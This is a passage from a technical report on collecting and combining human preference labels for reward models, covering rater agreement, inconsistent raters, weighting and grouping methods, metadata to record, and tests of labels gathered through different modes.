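Pairs with low agreement gave the worst results in all three tasks, but pairs with high agreement still did worse than random pairs for standing and walking, and about the same for running. This may be because the clearest pairs all provide similar information, so the reward model learns little about finer differences.

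The test was weak, though. With only 173 pairs, the top 100 and bottom 100 shared 27. Only about 30 pairs had even moderate agreement, so most of the "highest agreement" set was contested as well. The researchers also drew several random sets but had only one top-100 set for each task, so a few unhelpful pairs could have lowered the top-100 score by chance.

The later rounds give another reason not to treat agreement as a measure of quality. Metcalf and colleagues also trained figures on synthetic labels, which favoured the clip that scored higher on the simulator's formula. Human agreement was lowest in the rounds after the first, yet human labels gave better results there than synthetic labels on the same pairs (for walking, for example, 0.87 against 0.69). The researchers suggest that ties helped. People could say that two clips were equally good, but the synthetic labels always marked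 one as better, however small the difference.

Agreement was highest in the last round, but the figures trained on human labels then fell behind those trained on synthetic labels. Over the rest of training, they averaged 0.61 against 0.96 for standing, and 0.80 against 0.91 for walking. Metcalf and colleagues think that people struggled to guide the figures once the clips were close to the goal. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the rise in agreement, which the researchers elsewhere take as a sign that the task had become easier. Raters may instead have agreed on a standard that differed from the simulator's. The figure that learned to walk from human labels was running, with both feet off the ground at times. The comparison also favours synthetic labels, because the same formula produced them and measured the results.

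Gooding and Mansoor (2023) ran a similar test on text in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' dataset that had more than one label. Raters split 22 to 0 on one pair of summaries and 11 to 11 on another. Gooding and Mansoor made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels, and one chosen at random. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 randomly chosen comparisons.

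The reward model trained on a spread of agreement levels was the most accurate and improved fastest. The one trained on low-agreement data was clearly the worst, as in the robot experiment. Gooding and Mansoor also checked how well each model's scores matched experts' ratings of news summaries. In the table, 1 means the model and the experts put the summaries in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

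| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of levels | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Selecting by agreement seems to change which qualities a reward model learns. High-agreement comparisons produced the best match on factual consistency, perhaps because people easily agree that a false statement is bad. Comparisons with a spread of agreement levels did better on coherence and relevance but much worse on factual consistency. Random selection was never the worst and had the highest average of the four sets, so it looks like the safest default.

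These older results come from walking robots and from a reward model built on a 2020 dataset of summaries. More recently, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) described a reward model trained on 290,000 carefully selected pairs, 1.8% of a pool of 16 million. It outperformed the best earlier open model, which was nearly nine times its size. This is good evidence that selection can matter more than volume, but the selection relied on agreement between reward models, not between people. Fewer than 20 trained annotators supplied the human labels over about nine months, and software used those labels to help select millions of other pairs, so any habit the annotators shared could have spread to the whole pool.

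### Labels that express no stable preference

The methods so far assume that each rater has a preference, even if the label sometimes fails to record it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check this assumption before deciding how to combine labels. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same policy question at different times. These people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway.

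Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish three kinds of response that do not reflect a settled preference. They give examples from people in the PRISM dataset who scored the same chatbot answer more than once.

| Kind of response | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | Leave out or give less weight |
| Preference formed on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question, and interpret with caution |
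| Failure of the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |

Researchers examined 44 cases from the PRISM dataset in which someone gave an identical answer two scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 showed no preference, 14 showed a preference formed on the spot, and 4 showed a failure of the task. Only one seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view. These proportions don't describe PRISM as a whole, because the researchers selected cases that were already inconsistent. The classification also depends on their view of which content people could plausibly care about.

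It is unclear how common such contradictions are. The paper's main text gives the figure of about 20% mentioned in the first section, based on 683 pairs of near-identical material. An appendix gives 55%, based on about 44,000 pairs, at what it describes as the same similarity threshold.

Raters who have no preference do less harm to a reward model if they answer at random. If they choose at random between two greetings, about half will pick each one, and the model will correctly learn that the greetings are equally good, although the developer has wasted some money on the labels. If the same raters always click on the longer greeting, the model will learn to favour length. Preferences formed on the spot are more of a problem when a developer combines labels from different collection modes, because the screen layout or the medium may determine which quality a rater notices first.

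### Do inconsistent raters change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's judgement of harmfulness on 18.6% of prompts. The ratings come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people on Prolific scored the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The task is related to preference labelling, but the raters didn't choose between two outputs.

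The details in the appendix do not match the headline figure. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and called a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, instead of from all of them, changed the result for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11 prompts (7.3%). These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the researchers may have added the two to get the headline figure. If so, the figure for removing inconsistent raters should be about 11%.

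The rate in an ordinary dataset may be below even 11%, because Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts. They report that 64% of the set was written to fall near the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift in scores can change the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues also don't report how often two random groups of five from the full pool would disagree, which would show how many of the changes are due to chance.

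The measure of inconsistency has a more basic problem. Nobody rated the same prompt twice in this dataset, so the researchers compared each person's scores for different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, and called a person inconsistent if those scores varied a lot relative to their scores overall. The prompts on a theme range from mild to severe. Someone who gives a safety question 10 and a request for dangerous instructions 95 will look less consistent than someone who gives both 90. The earlier finding that consistent raters judged prompts about 13 points more harmful may therefore partly reflect people who rate everything on a sensitive theme as harmful.

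Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues' results suggest caution, since their attempts to filter preference labels usually made the reward model less accurate. Labels that raters marked with lower confidence were less useful than the others, but including them still improved the model.

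### Filtering, weighting and grouping raters

Filtering can also remove raters with unusual views. In a hypothetical group of 100 raters choosing between warm and blunt replies, 76 always prefer warmth, 14 always prefer bluntness, and 10 guess.

| Raters | Agreement with the others | Agreement with themselves on repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 76 who prefer warmth | 81% | 100% |
| 10 who guess | 50% | 50% |
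| 14 who prefer bluntness | 18% | 100% |

A developer who removed the raters with the lowest agreement with other raters would lose everyone who prefers bluntness before losing anyone who guesses. Filtering by self-agreement would remove the guessers instead. The same bias exists in real projects, but it is less extreme because people with unusual tastes still agree with the majority on many items.

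In Li and colleagues' data, disagreement about harm was partly systematic. People who had encountered more toxic behaviour online gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. These and other traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers allowed them to interact. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so filtering by consistency would not obviously exclude a particular demographic group. It could still exclude a point of view, since the raters it removed from this dataset were more permissive.

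Measuring self-agreement takes many labels from each person. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of items, at least 20 items after the original, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. But a rater would need to judge roughly 200 to 400 items to produce that many repeats, and someone who judges 20 pairs in an online session would produce only one or two. Even with 20 repeats, the score of a rater whose true self-agreement is 79% would have a standard deviation of 9 points, so a strict cut-off would remove some reliable people by chance.

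Weighting is less drastic because it reduces unreliable raters' influence without removing it entirely. The developer multiplies each label's penalty by a weight between 0 and 1. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a well-known method for estimating reliability. It starts with the majority label for each item, measures how often each rater matches it, and then recalculates the labels with more weight on the raters who matched more often. It repeats these steps until the results stop changing. If raters make independent errors, the best weight for a vote is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rater's chance of being right. A rater with p = 0.9 then counts twice as much as one with p = 0.75.

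This works well when there is a right answer, but it can fail badly when there isn't. In the example above, the raters who prefer bluntness never match the majority. The formula gives a negative weight for any p below 0.5, so their votes for the blunt reply count as evidence for the warm one. Basing the weights on hidden repeats avoids this, because people with minority tastes can score as highly as anyone else.

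If the raters have different but stable preferences, the developer can sort them into groups and train a reward model for each. The software starts with a rough grouping and fits a reward model to each group's labels. It then moves each rater to the group whose model best predicts their choices, and repeats the fitting and moving. Suppose one group picks the warm reply 80% of the time and the other picks it 30% of the time. With five relevant labels per person, the software would correctly place about 94% of the first group and 84% of the second. This kind of grouping is impossible with only one label per rater.

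Li and colleagues found that models predicted harm ratings significantly better when they took account of the individual rater, though there was still much room for improvement. A developer who groups raters and scores each group separately can let users choose a style, but for a single public answer someone still has to decide how much each group's preference counts. Ghafouri and colleagues add that raters who interpret "helpful" differently may look like groups with different values, and that in this case the developer should clarify the instructions before building separate models.

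### What to record

Developers can use these methods only if the dataset contains more than the chosen and rejected outputs. The list below gives the additional data they need and the checks from earlier sections.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| An anonymous code for each rater, with every label, tie and repeat | Measuring self-agreement, and weighting or grouping raters |
| Setting, medium and type of device | Separating or reweighting the modes |
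| Place in the session, and which output came first | Detecting fatigue and position effects |
| Time of day and time taken | Detecting drift and skimming |
| Pay, and whether it was by the hour or the task | Checking whether groups had different incentives |
| Versions of the instructions, the interface and the system that wrote the outputs | Distinguishing changes in raters from changes in the task |
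| Excluded raters and labels, with reasons | Repeating the analysis with them included |

To detect drift, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and regular audits. Stiennon and colleagues used a simple version: they included comparisons between the same early model's summaries and human-written ones in most of their batches, and tracked how often raters preferred each. A steady change would have suggested that the raters' standards were shifting, but the rate stayed roughly constant. A developer can also use these comparisons to find differences between modes by including them in both.

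### Testing a reward model on labels from another mode

Suppose a developer has text labels and wants to know whether they are suitable for training a voice assistant. A reward model trained on them correctly predicts 72% of new text labels but only 66% of speech labels. The gap could mean that listeners want different answers, or that their labels contain more random errors. To find out, the developer should train a second reward model on the same number of speech labels and test both models on both kinds of label.

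| What differs | Labels used for training | Accuracy on text labels | Accuracy on speech labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech labels have more random errors | Text | 72% | 66% |
| | Speech | 70% | 65% |
| Listeners want different answers | Text | 72% | 60% |
| | Speech | 63% | 67% |

More errors in the speech labels make those labels harder for both models to predict and slightly weaken the model trained on them, but they don't give each model an advantage on its own kind of label. If that advantage appears, as in the last two rows, preferences differ between the two modes, and the developer should not use text labels alone for the voice assistant. Kern and colleagues used a similar design to compare screen layouts for classifying tweets and found no such advantage.

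The test labels should come from raters and prompts that were not used to train either model, and the prompts should be the same in both media. If a rater contributes to both training and testing, a model may score well by learning that person's habits. Distinguishing 67% accuracy from 60% takes about 740 test labels per model when the models are tested on separate items. Testing both on the same items usually takes fewer labels, but more are needed if a few people supply most of them.

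The developer should also include pairs of nearly equal answers in the test, because a change of medium may matter most for them. Stiennon and colleagues chose between reward models using only labels they expected to match their own judgement at least 80% of the time. This gives a clearer signal about obvious differences but is a weaker test of close ones.

Accuracy on existing pairs is still an incomplete test, because training can lead the assistant to produce answers unlike any the raters saw. Before relying on text labels, the developer could train one version of the assistant with each reward model and have new listeners compare the spoken answers. If listeners prefer the version trained on speech labels by more than a margin set in advance, those labels are probably worth the extra cost.
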